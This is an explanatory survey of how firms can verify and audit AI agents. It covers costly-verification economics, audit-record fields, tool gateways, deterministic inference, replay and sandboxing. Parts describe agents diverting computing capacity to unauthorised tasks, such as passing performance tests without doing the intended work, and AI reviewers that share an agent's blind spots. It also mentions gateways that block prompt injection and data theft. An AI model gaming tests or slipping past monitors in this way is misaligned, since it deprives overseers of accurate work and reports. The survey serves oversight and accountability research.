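Even a firm that bore all the harm would not investigate every email. Robert Townsend set out the standard economic account of such situations in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). One party to a contract knows something that affects the payment, such as how much a business earned, and the other can find it out only by paying for a check. If the payment depended on unchecked reports, the informed party would report whatever suited it best. The parties therefore fix one payment for all the unchecked cases and check the others. With a loan, for example, the lender examines the borrower's books only if the borrower claims to be unable to make the fixed repayment.

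A warranty on an AI agent could work similarly. Suppose the supplier promises to compensate the firm for losses from misdirected emails. The firm knows how much it lost, but the supplier has to pay for an investigation to find out. Suppose also that cover is worth 20% more to the firm than the payout costs the supplier, because the firm wants protection against large losses. If an investigation costs $2,000, cover is worthwhile only for losses above $10,000, where the extra 20% exceeds that cost. Under the contract, the supplier therefore investigates claims above $10,000 and pays nothing on smaller ones.

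If better records cut the cost of an investigation to $200, the threshold falls to $1,000. The firm is covered for many more losses, and total spending on investigations may rise. For example, with two losses a year above $10,000 and thirty above $1,000, the supplier would spend $6,000 a year on investigations instead of $4,000.

Townsend also showed that checking at random can sometimes do better. Suppose a supplier can avoid a $10,000 payment by falsely denying fault, but must pay $50,000 if an investigation exposes the lie. Investigating one denial in five is enough to remove the gain. If the supplier could afford to pay only $20,000, the firm would have to investigate half of all denials. Cheaper investigations leave these rates unchanged but make them less expensive to maintain, and they allow smaller penalties. Catalini and colleagues expect such sampling to become unavoidable, because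 the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of experts who can review their work.

The basic model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but checks of agent logs often don't. If the surviving records settle only half of all disputes, the firm must investigate two denials in five for the same deterrence. Using AI to review AI could similarly weaken checks while making them look cheaper. Catalini and colleagues warn that a reviewer built like the agent may have the same blind spots, in which case a larger share of work would pass as checked while more failures went unnoticed.

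### When owners may verify too much

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) reaches a less straightforward conclusion about under-investment. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in a personal capacity, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the intended work. Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less rewarding, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for software that doesn't do what the firm needs.

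If firms' AI capacity stays the same, more verification reduces diversion, but owners do not necessarily buy too little of it. Each owner decides how much to buy assuming that wages won't change. When all owners verify more, useful production expands and firms compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly undoes the reduction in diversion. If there were no other considerations, a small coordinated cut in verification would make people better off.

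Pinter then adds the risk of an event that destroys part of everyone's income and becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. A firm's verification now also protects other firms, as in Catalini and colleagues' argument, but this benefit may or may not outweigh the wage effect.

Pinter reaches a firmer result about shifting spending from AI capacity to verification. If agents divert some capacity and there is a common risk, a small coordinated shift improves welfare, provided that the feedback between risk and diversion is not too strong. Better control makes up for the smaller amount of AI, so useful output does not fall, while diversion and the risk of a common loss both decrease. He cautions that a subsidy for verification would generally have different effects and need its own analysis.

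The model is not based on empirical estimates. Pinter took some of its parameters from twelve responses in which four language models assessed how much capacity agents would divert and how likely and severe a common loss would be. He did not ask them what verification costs or how well it works. Verification in his model also acts on the agent's incentives in advance, so a log read after a failure would have a comparable effect only if the firm or supplier used it to change how the agent behaves.

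### Verification costs and adoption

The cost of checking may also affect how firms buy AI services. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) considers general-purpose agents that handle a user's request by calling on specialised services from several companies. These agents make services cheap to combine, which should lead more specialist companies to sell their products as callable components. Hydari and Muzaffar propose that this effect weakens when outputs are expensive to verify or when responsibility for them is difficult to transfer. Their claim is about the adoption of this business model, not the use of AI in general.

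Extracting dates from a contract is a task suited to an outside component, because anyone can compare the result with the document. A court filing is less suited to one, because the lawyer who files it remains responsible for it even if someone has perfectly verified its citations. Cheaper verification therefore removes the obstacle of checking the work but not the obstacle of responsibility for it. As verification gets cheaper, Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to move the execution of tasks to outside components first, and responsibility for the results later, if at all. Certification, warranties and insurance can help with both obstacles.

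Hydari and Muzaffar predict that a firm that finds checking expensive will keep the work within a system whose evidence and approvals it controls. Catalini and colleagues predict that such a firm will often deploy the agent anyway and leave the work unchecked. The two predictions are compatible if they apply to different firms. Hydari and Muzaffar assume that someone will have to defend the output, as auditors and doctors do, whereas Catalini and colleagues are most worried about cases where nobody has to. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their propositions with five fields, including legal services and procurement, but do not test the propositions.

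They also argue that a party that controls records and review procedures will invest more in improving them if it can capture the returns. The company that runs an agent may therefore have the best reason to invest in the agent's log, but Zhao and colleagues' proof shows why an auditor cannot rely on that log alone.

### The incentive not to keep records

A company may also have a reason to keep no log, because others can use the log as evidence against it. Suppose claims against a company average 100 each. Without a log, the company pays in 30% of cases, whether or not it was at fault. With a log, it pays in 90% of the cases in which it was at fault and 5% of the others. The log then cuts the average payment per claim from 30 to 13.5 if the company is at fault in a tenth of all claims, but raises it to 47.5 if the company is at fault in half of them.

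In this invented example, a log reduces payments only for firms that are at fault in less than about 29% of claims, so the firms most often at fault have the least reason to keep one. Higher liability strengthens their incentive to avoid logging. If the average claim doubles to 200, the log costs the second firm an extra 35 per claim instead of 17.5. The firm would still want to prevent failures, but it would prefer methods that create no record, such as blocking suspicious emails without logging why.

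Catalini and colleagues group strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit-trail requirements together, on the grounds that all three make companies bear more of the risk. However, an audit-trail requirement directly obliges companies to keep logs, whereas liability without such a requirement may discourage them from keeping logs.

The incentive reverses if missing records count against the firm. If firms without a log had to pay in 95% of cases, even a firm that was always at fault would do slightly better with a log. Legal presumptions about withheld evidence reduce the incentive to go without logs, but to remove it completely, a rule would also have to cover logs that a firm never created. Such a rule would penalize firms that lose records by accident, for instance in a storage migration, but it would also give them a reason to keep a second copy.

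Lawmakers could instead reward firms for keeping records. Catalini and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for systems with strong provenance records, independent audits and reliable ways to reverse an agent's actions. If firms with logs paid only half of each claim when they were at fault, the firm at fault in half of all claims would pay an average of 25 per claim, less than the 30 it pays without a log. However, the people it harmed would recover less for each failure they proved.

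None of the three papers models this incentive, so they offer no evidence of how often it affects what firms record. The example also leaves out ways a log can save a firm money. The firm with the misdirected contract could use one to find and correct a bad entry in its address book. It could also use the log in a claim of its own, if the log showed that the supplier had changed the model the night before.

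## Measurements of structured logging

A log can support the firm's claim against its supplier only if it contains more than engineers usually record for their own use. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes debugging logs from audit records on this basis. Programmers choose what goes into a debugging log, and they expect a colleague to read it when fixing a fault. An entry such as "email tool OK, 412 ms" would help someone find out whether the email tool was down on Tuesday, but not who received the contract.

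An auditor may read a record years later, without knowing the system and with other records missing. Tallam therefore requires that every record have the same fields, that every decision produce a record, that later changes be detectable, and that an auditor with only some of the records still be able to narrow down what the system could have done. Tallam calls such records "complete by construction" because a central policy engine produces one for each decision it makes. This claim is too strong, because an action that never reaches the engine leaves no record.

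Saving every conversation with the model is not enough either. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, argues in an opinion piece that a log of prompts and answers is only a transcript. In its example, an assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay from an employee who had no right to the data. The transcript shows the question and the answer, but not which files the assistant retrieved, whether the employee was allowed to see them, or whether any check ran.

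### A record for the misdirected contract

The table shows a possible audit record for the misdirected email. The values are invented, and most of the fields come from an example by Zhao and colleagues, which has no field for the result or the policy version.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | document-agent 2.4.1 | Whether the firm had approved this version |
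| Acting for | Employee 117 | Whose request and permissions the agent was using |
| Tool | send_email | Which rules apply |
| Full arguments | To: j.martin@northfield.example; attachment hash c7e0…5b | Where the agent sent the file, and which file it was |
| Result | Mail gateway accepted message 88213 | Whether the action took effect |
| Authorization | Grant: none; employee 117 clicked "confirm" in chat at 15:40:05 | Whether a valid approval came first |
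| Policy version | External email policy, version 3 | Which rule was in force |
| Time | Tuesday, 15:40:07 | The order of approval and sending |
| Correlation identifier | Task 308, call 4 | Which entries in other logs belong to the same action |

The "acting for" field is simple here because one employee instructed one agent. If that agent had passed the job to a second agent that handled mail, a record of the second agent alone would not show who had asked for the email. Tallam therefore requires every record to include the whole chain of delegation, along with the specific policy clauses behind each decision. The policy version matters because, if the firm tightened its rules on Wednesday, an auditor might otherwise judge Tuesday's email by the new rules.

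The software can fill in the result only after the call. If it waits until then to write the whole entry and crashes just after sending the email, the log has no record of it. Tallam's design avoids this by opening a provisional record when the agent makes its decision and completing it later. An auditor who finds an entry with no result then knows that the agent attempted something and that the outcome is unknown.

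Even this record does not show where the wrong address came from. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. An auditor would have to follow the correlation identifier back to the address-book lookup earlier in the task. If the lookup returned the stranger's address, the address book was wrong or the agent searched for the wrong person. If it returned the lawyer's address, something changed it between the lookup and the call.

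### Where to write the record

The record can come from the agent's own software, from a *tool gateway* (a checkpoint that each tool call passes through before it runs), or from the service that receives the action, here the firm's mail gateway.

| Writer | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | The employee's request, the model's replies, failed attempts and the order of steps | Anything the software drops or misreports, and what happened after the call |
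| Tool gateway | The tool, its full arguments, the policy decision and any approval, including for calls it blocks | Calls that take another route, and often who first asked for the action |
| Receiving service | The actual recipient, the file delivered and the time | Blocked attempts, the original request and sometimes which program used the account |

The logs of the tool gateway and the mail gateway complement each other. A blocked first attempt would appear only in the tool gateway's log, since nothing reached the mail system. If a faulty mail tool attached a different file from the one in the tool call, only the mail gateway's log would show it. If the address and file match in both logs, the auditor can rule out the mail tool and look for the cause further upstream.

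An auditor can compare the records only if something links them. Zhao and colleagues advise firms to put the correlation identifier on every email and have the mail gateway record which program sent it. They also recommend that the gateway check for a matching grant before delivery, which would have stopped the contract. In Tallam's design, each system that enforces a decision signs a short record that an auditor can verify without the others. Its identifiers point to related records, so the auditor can tell what is missing if those are lost.

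### What a tool gateway costs

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a tool gateway called Aegis. It extracts the text from each call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the firm's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. For each call it records the tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision, in signed and hash-chained entries. Nian and colleagues report these measurements:

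- Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%.
- It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set that included prompt injection, unauthorized tool use and data theft.
- It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, or six of them.

A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a one-second response. Twenty tool calls would add about a sixth of a second. These figures exclude the time a person takes to review a held call, which would usually be far longer.

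The results on accuracy are weaker evidence. The 48 attacks were not a random sample of real ones, and even if they had been, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. The harmless calls were routine database queries, file reads, requests to other services and text processing, so the false-alarm rate for a law firm's outgoing email could be quite different. Two of the three people who wrote *AEGIS* also wrote *Auditable Agents*, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their case would be stronger with independent replication.

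Other teams have timed similar systems, each testing its own. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) reports a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds over 10,000 simulated traces, and 21.7 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Of that median delay, checking the policy took 6.8 milliseconds, and hashing the record and writing it to the ledger took 1.2. On these figures, if a firm already checks every call, adding a tamper-evident record would account for about a tenth of the total delay.

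*Governed MCP* (2026), which places a tool gateway in the operating system's kernel, reports that adding an audit record to a hash chain takes 0.73 microseconds. *AgentWall* (2026) reports an average of 0.198 milliseconds for a policy decision, excluding logging. Its test was so small that the slowest call set the 95th percentile, and the system refused one command that it should have referred to a person. The figures are not directly comparable because the teams timed different steps, but the software checks added little to the user's wait in all of these tests.

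*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents an open-source Python library that logs how an organisation trains, evaluates and deploys a model. Staff can also record approvals and exceptions in the same hash-chained file. Such a log could show whether the firm changed the agent's model or prompts on Monday night and who approved the change. The supplier would have to log its own changes. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead as modest but report no measurement of it.

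### Shared formats

A firm's records are easier to compare with its supplier's if both use the same fields. Many engineers use tracing tools that follow a request from one system to the next. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common field names for these traces, including a set for generative AI. Tallam designed the correlation identifiers in the audit record to fit existing tracing conventions, so that an investigator can move between the record and the traces. A trace alone may be inadequate, however. Nian and colleagues cite a survey of 17 tools for observing agents. The survey acknowledged that links between steps could be missing, and it offered no way to protect the evidence or assign responsibility.

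Ojewale and colleagues propose a common core format for audit events, with fixed fields for the event, time, system, actor, model, dataset, deployment, hashes and an optional signature. Everything else goes into a free-form field called "details". An email's recipient, for example, would have to go there, and the core format does not require it. An industry could add a profile with more compulsory fields, for example one that requires an approval before every deployment.

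The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting guidance on using existing standards to authenticate and authorize AI agents. Part of the guidance covers audit records. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) was the original proposal. An IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, known as AIMS, which may still change and creates no legal duty.

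Zhao and colleagues examined the seven audit fields that AIMS sets as a minimum. The fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. AIMS also requires audit records to be tamper-evident. A firm could therefore meet the minimum with a tamper-evident record that shows its agent sent an email, but not to whom. Nobody could tell from that record whether the email broke a rule about recipients. Zhao and colleagues note that OWASP, a non-profit foundation, does ask firms to log these arguments in its security guidance.

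### Redaction at the time of recording

Firms may want to keep some arguments out of the log to protect privacy. Ojewale and colleagues' library instead stores hashes of each request and response, with an optional short preview that it can redact by default. They suggest keeping fuller logs elsewhere under stricter access controls. Tallam allows the policy engine to redact a field before it seals the record but not afterwards, since a later change would look like tampering.

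A firm therefore has to decide what to redact before it knows what the dispute will be about. The consequences depend on the method, as the recipient's address shows:

| What the log keeps | Did the email go to the lawyer? | Did it leave the firm? | Who received it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full address | Can tell | Can tell | Can tell |
| Domain only | Can tell only if the domain is not the lawyer's | Can tell | Can identify the organisation at most |
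| Hash of the address | Can tell, by hashing the lawyer's address | Can tell with a complete list of the firm's own addresses | Can tell only by guessing the right address |
| Nothing | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Hashed addresses can still be identified, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. To prevent this, the firm would need to include a secret key in the calculation and control who holds it. For hashed attachments, an auditor with a copy of the contract can confirm that the agent sent that exact file. But if someone has since corrected a comma, the hashes will not match, and the auditor cannot tell from them that the two drafts are nearly the same.

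Redaction harms auditability less when another system keeps what the log omits. If the mail gateway already retains full addresses, the agent's log can hold hashes and a correlation identifier, and an auditor with permission can use the identifier to look up the addresses. This fails if the firm applies the same redaction rule to both systems or removes the identifier along with the personal data.

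### Effects on detection, adjudication and operating cost

Aegis's score on the 48 attacks is the closest these tests come to measuring detection, but the policy check produced that result. A gateway that blocked the same calls without logging them would have scored just as well. A general scan for attacks might have let the contract through, since the email tool and the address were both legitimate. Nian and colleagues give no figures for the delay between a violation and its discovery.

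The evidence on adjudication is also indirect. Tallam tested whether an auditor with incomplete records could work out a range of actions that included everything the agent had done. This succeeded in all 1,000 synthetic workflows. However, a range that included every possible action would also pass, so the result does not show that the range was narrow enough to settle a dispute. Tallam's definition requires the range to narrow as more records become available, yet the paper describes the measured range as never shrinking. No one was asked to reach a verdict from the records in either this test or the Aegis tests.

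The evidence on overhead is better, at least for delay. False alarms could easily be a greater burden than the added milliseconds. If an agent fleet made 10,000 calls a day and Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of them, staff would have 120 unnecessary reviews, which at two minutes each would take four hours a day. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can generate millions of records, which people can use only with tools that search and summarise them. Storing the records also costs money, and a hash chain complicates deleting old entries. Tallam notes that a firm must either keep enough hashes to verify the remaining entries or accept a date before which nobody can check whether the log is intact.

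## Measurements of version pinning, determinism and replay

An auditor who finds a stranger's address in an agent's tool call can resend the same input to test whether the model would produce the address again. On most servers the result is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when nobody has changed anything.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

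A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a score, or *logit*, for every token it could write next. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the server always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often gives different answers, because the scores change slightly from one run to the next.

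The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

Real chips keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size changes the order of a sum. Suppose a graphics chip (GPU) has to add up the numbers in each row of a table with four columns. If the batch contains only one row, the software splits it between two of its processors, which compute (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, there is enough work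 for each processor to take whole rows and add up each one from left to right. For the row 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, the three-digit computer gets 101 the first way and 100 the second. The scores for the firm's request can therefore depend on how many other customers' requests arrived at the same moment.

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave this explanation in September 2025. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured the effect. They ran 350 requests one at a time and again in changing batches, then compared the 512-token answers. Typically the first few hundred tokens were identical, and some answers matched throughout. But once one token differed, the rest of the answer usually diverged almost immediately, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

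One different token may be enough to change what an agent does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2 of 188 function-calling queries produced a different call when the batch shape changed. On one type of GPU, the default software for part of the computation gave varying results even when a request ran alone. At the 280th token of one answer, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the ranking of the top two tokens. Switching that software off stopped the variation.

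### The price of determinism

Horace He and colleagues proposed *batch-invariant* software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Two widely used open-source inference servers, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on this idea. Batch-invariant software is slower because no single order suits both small and large batches. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, by 24% to 36%.

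Their own system, LLM-42, applies determinism only to requests that ask for it:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary, fast way.
2. It recomputes them in a single pass whose shape never changes.
3. It releases the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the recomputed token at that position, and discards the rest.
4. It continues from the last released token.

CoRun, built by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, keeps the fast software and instead controls how requests are batched. It processes each prompt separately, then pads the batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, which was 256 in their tests. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, padding wastes computation when few requests are active. With one active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64.

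The determinism check used 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each. The chosen tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. The matching probabilities are the stronger evidence. Eight matching tokens would show little by themselves, because answers often diverge only after hundreds of tokens.

BlockLock gives each prompt in a batch a row of fixed width, so changes to the other prompts don't alter the shape of the batch in which the protected request runs. Qi and colleagues found that all the pairs of runs they compared produced identical answers with BlockLock, compared with 52.59% under ordinary batching. BlockLock increased latency by 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM and by 0.5% to 0.8% in PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. These figures come from batches of four requests with 64 tokens of output each, and the overhead was 43.5% for one group of code-editing requests.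 The guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size and row width, so an investigator who wants to repeat a run needs to know both.

The teams' measurements of LLM-42 differ. Gond and colleagues had to recompute at most 11% of tokens when they processed large sets of requests offline. Zhao, Yang and colleagues measured 18% on a model of similar size and 45% on a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They also found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request had to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues timed only one small model, so the higher figures are probably a better guide for large mixture-of-experts models.

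### When few requests must be repeatable

Most of a supplier's customers will never need to repeat a run. Gond and colleagues tested a server that generated 931 tokens per second for eleven requests. When one request needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch in its deterministic mode, and throughput dropped to 415 tokens per second, compared with 911 using LLM-42.

Suppose a supplier needs 100 GPUs for its ordinary traffic, and one request in eleven must now be repeatable. If its whole service behaved like that small test, it would need:

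| Arrangement | Calculation | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode for all requests | 100 × 931/415 | 224 |
| Separate deterministic servers for one request in eleven | 90.9 + 9.1 × 931/415 | 111 |
| LLM-42 on all servers | 100 × 931/911 | 102 |

If only 1% of requests had to be repeatable, running them on separate servers would bring the total to about 101, provided those servers had enough requests to fill their batches. Switching modes one batch at a time would save little, because with batches of 256 and the 1% spread at random, about 92% of batches would contain at least one request that had to be repeatable.

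The firm could therefore ask for determinism only when the model's answer might trigger an action outside the firm, such as an email. It has to decide before the run, because if the server produced Tuesday's answer in its fast mode, a deterministic rerun on Wednesday may not match it.

### A stricter definition of determinism

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vosti* that batch size is only one of the things a server varies. They define determinism for the whole system, under a fixed configuration that includes the weights, number formats, software and hardware. The system is deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for any random choices produce the same tokens and bit-identical scores at every output position that both runs reach. One run may stop earlier, but its output must match the beginning of the longer one.

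This definition does not cover the quality of the answers. Qin and colleagues point out that a server returning only zeros would be deterministic.

They tested four ways in which a server can vary its work, making 784 comparisons for each model and configuration. The table gives the results for Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google. The last column covers four configurations, two for vLLM's batch-invariant mode and two for SGLang's deterministic mode.

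| Variation | What differs between the runs | Vosti: matches | vLLM and SGLang: matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch composition | Which other requests share the batch | 296 of 296 | 193 to 256 |
| Chunked prefill | The size of the pieces in which the server reads the prompt | 90 of 90 | 0 to 70 |
| Prefill and decode | Whether the server reads a piece of text or generates it | 384 of 384 | 3 to 192 |
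| Prefix reuse | Whether the server reuses stored work from an earlier request | 14 of 14 | 9 to 13 |

On Llama3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, three of these four configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth, an SGLang configuration, matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between reading and generating, and in 13 of the 14 comparisons on stored work. A mismatch means at least one score differed, which does not necessarily change the answer. Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a bug.

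The difference between reading and generating matters for audits because an auditor would naturally check a logged answer by giving the model the prompt and answer together, which is much faster than generating the answer again. On that SGLang configuration, an honest supplier would have failed an exact check at 381 of 384 positions. Prefix reuse matters particularly for agents because each step repeats most of the previous step's text.

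Vosti, the inference server that Qin and colleagues built, chooses its GPU programs in advance, whatever the load. It reuses stored work only when the preceding tokens are exactly the same. Qin and colleagues proved that these rules satisfy their definition. They used one tool to check the scheduling and storage and another for the GPU programs. The scheduling and storage proof took 64,952 lines for 14,043 lines of code. The overall proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. It also assumes that certain values stay finite, which Vosti does not check as it runs.

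Vosti passed all 784 comparisons on each of seven models, or 5,488 in total. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode and completed simulated agent sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang, and it processed prompts more slowly than either server. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, so the proof does not cover the systems that serve the largest models.

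### Three operations called replay

Engineers use "replay" to mean reading a record, re-running the agent's code on recorded responses, or calling the live model again. These three activities provide very different evidence.

An investigator can read the record step by step without running anything. This shows him where the wrong address first appeared, but only if the record is complete and genuine.

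In *mocked replay*, the agent's code runs again on saved responses from the model and the tools, much as PeerReview reruns a program on its logged inputs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that reruns agents on saved tool results. If the rerun departs from the record, NovaFabric stops with an error. This is sensible because a replay that continued with live tools might send the contract to the stranger again. The paper presents no new experiments and leaves an evaluation of tool replay to future work.

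Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that calling the live model again is a new experiment, because suppliers change their models. Shah (2026) therefore does not claim that such a rerun reproduces the original. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay*, a tool for finding which step of a run caused a failure, instead reports how often the model's new actions match the recorded ones.

| Operation | What it can show about the email | What it leaves open |
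|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | The address book returned the lawyer's address, but the tool call contained the stranger's | Whether the record is accurate |
| Re-running the code on recorded responses | Given those responses, the agent's software produces the same tool call | Why the model gave that response |
| Calling the live model again | How often the model chooses the stranger's address now | Whether it is the same model as on Tuesday, and what that model would have done |

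If the code produces a different tool call when given Tuesday's responses, either the record is wrong or the firm's software has changed. The firm can find this out without the supplier's help.

### What a firm can and cannot pin

Repeating a run exactly means keeping everything that affects the result the same. A firm can do this if it runs the model on its own machines, but it controls much less if it uses a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's machines.

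| Item | On the firm's own machines | On a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and agent software | The firm can fix them | The firm can fix them |
| Temperature and random seed | The firm can fix them | Only if the supplier offers the setting |
| Weights | The firm can keep a copy | The supplier controls them |
| Number formats, inference software and GPU type | The firm can fix them | The supplier controls them |
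| Batch size and shape | The firm can fix them, or run one request at a time | The supplier controls them |

The last row describes a cheap option for small firms. Shah observed exact replay from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. He notes that some current frontier models on hosted services may not accept a temperature setting.

Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that users of a hosted model depend on a supplier that can change the model or withdraw the service. Seyedkazemi Ardebili adds that weights and the routing of requests to models can change without notice. Once the supplier has retired a version, nobody can rerun it to test it.

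When a firm uses a hosted model, the saved responses may be the only surviving evidence of what the model did. The firm should store them in full, along with any version name the supplier returns. That name is only the supplier's claim, and it may not cover the inference software or number formats. A contract could require the supplier to announce changes and keep old weights for a set period.

The firm can also check for unannounced updates by sending the same test prompts every morning. Because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, the firm first needs to know how much they usually vary. If about 2 answers in 188 normally change and 30 change one morning, the supplier has probably altered something.

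### Checks with a tolerance

Refereed delegation needs bit-identical results, but a check that an answer came from the claimed model can sometimes be *tolerance-based*, allowing for the small differences that rounding causes. TOPLOC and DiFR, both from 2025, are tolerance-based methods. TOPLOC compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, and DiFR can compare the answer's tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed.

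In a simple version for temperature zero, the checker would give a trusted copy of the model the prompt and the logged answer, then measure how far each logged token's score is below the highest score at that position. If the supplier used the claimed model, the gap should almost always be zero, with an occasional small gap where two tokens were nearly tied. In a case Qi and colleagues describe, a change of 0.125 in one score was enough to reverse the order of two such tokens. A different model would choose tokens that the claimed model scores much lower, and over a few hundred tokens this should become obvious.

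If the checker sets the tolerance too tight, honest suppliers fail because of rounding, but if it is too loose, a supplier could save money with a slightly compressed version of the model and still pass. At higher temperatures an honest server sometimes picks a low-scoring token by chance, so the checker also needs the random seed.

This check requires the weights, so an outside user usually can't run it on a closed model, but an auditor with access could run it on the firm's behalf. The result might also help with the misdirected email. If the lawyer's address and the stranger's were nearly tied, the choice may have depended on Tuesday's batch, and a correct answer on Wednesday would prove very little.

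### From repeating a failure to explaining it

Even if the agent emails the stranger in all 100 replays, the firm still doesn't know which step to fix. To find the cause, an investigator has to change something and see whether the outcome changes.

Shah's tool does this by keeping the run as it was up to a chosen step, letting the model decide that step again, and continuing to the end many times. The share of bad outcomes shows how much the step mattered. There is a complication, because repeating an early step also repeats every later one. Suppose the agent searches the address book, picks an entry and sends the file, and an investigator gets these invented results:

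| Repeated from | Emails to the stranger |
|---|---|
| Searching the address book | 30 of 100 |
| Picking an entry | 30 of 100 |
| Sending the file | 100 of 100 |

The search seems to matter, but only because the agent then picks an entry again. By the time the agent sends the file, the mistake has already happened. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference, which here is the choice of entry.

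This method can mislead when two steps cause a failure only in combination, because each then appears fully responsible. In these cases, the tool averages a step's effect over different combinations of fixed and repeated steps. In an artificial example with two equally responsible steps, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the blame and assigned almost none to a third, irrelevant step. Shah tested the methods only on artificial examples like this one, and they do not cover tools with real side effects.

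Some of these experiments need fewer runs on a deterministic server. The firm could correct one address-book entry, run the task once, and see whether the email goes to the lawyer. One run would show whether the edit changed the result, but the edit may have mattered only because it upset a near-tie. The firm should also try a few irrelevant edits, such as adding a space to the prompt. If those change the recipient too, the address-book entry does not explain the failure.

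### Effects on detection, adjudication and operating cost

Replay normally begins after someone has noticed a failure, so its effect on detection is mostly indirect. Determinism helps engineers who rerun old tasks after an update, because a changed answer on a deterministic server means that something in the setup has changed. Under ordinary batching, nearly half of the pairs that Qi and colleagues compared differed even without such a change. None of the teams measured how many faults engineers caught by rerunning tasks, or how soon.

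These tests didn't measure adjudication directly either, since nobody used a rerun to settle a dispute. The results do show when a rerun could count as evidence. If a deterministic server picks the lawyer's address on Wednesday after picking a different one on Tuesday, the input or the configuration must have changed. None of the systems guarantees identical results across different types of GPU, so a firm that expects a dispute in two years would need access to the same hardware and software then.

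Slower response is the best-measured effect of determinism, and its size depends heavily on load. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues measured a median response time of 2.15 seconds in SGLang's ordinary mode and 4.64 seconds in its deterministic mode. At 18 requests per second, the medians were 2.84 and 10.6 seconds. With LLM-42 and 2% of requests deterministic, the median at 12 requests per second was 2.21 seconds. These figures don't include the cost of keeping old weights and hardware, or the work of the investigation itself. Testing each step of a ten-step run 100 times, for example, would take 1,000 partial reruns, all with live calls to the model.

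## Measurements of sandboxing and privilege separation

An investigator has fewer steps to test if most of the system could not have sent the email. However, nearly all available measurements of sandboxing and privilege separation concern how well they prevent harm or how much they slow a system down.

### How a sandbox restricts a program

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request, called a *system call*, to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how they handle these calls:

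- An ordinary *container* uses the host machine's kernel, which shows the program only its own files, processes and network. All the containers on a machine depend on the same kernel, so a flaw in it can affect them all.
- A *user-space kernel*, such as gVisor, intercepts the program's system calls and handles them in a process with few privileges. The program has no direct contact with the host's kernel.
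- A small virtual machine, or *microVM*, has its own kernel and simulated hardware. Firecracker is a well-known system for running microVMs.

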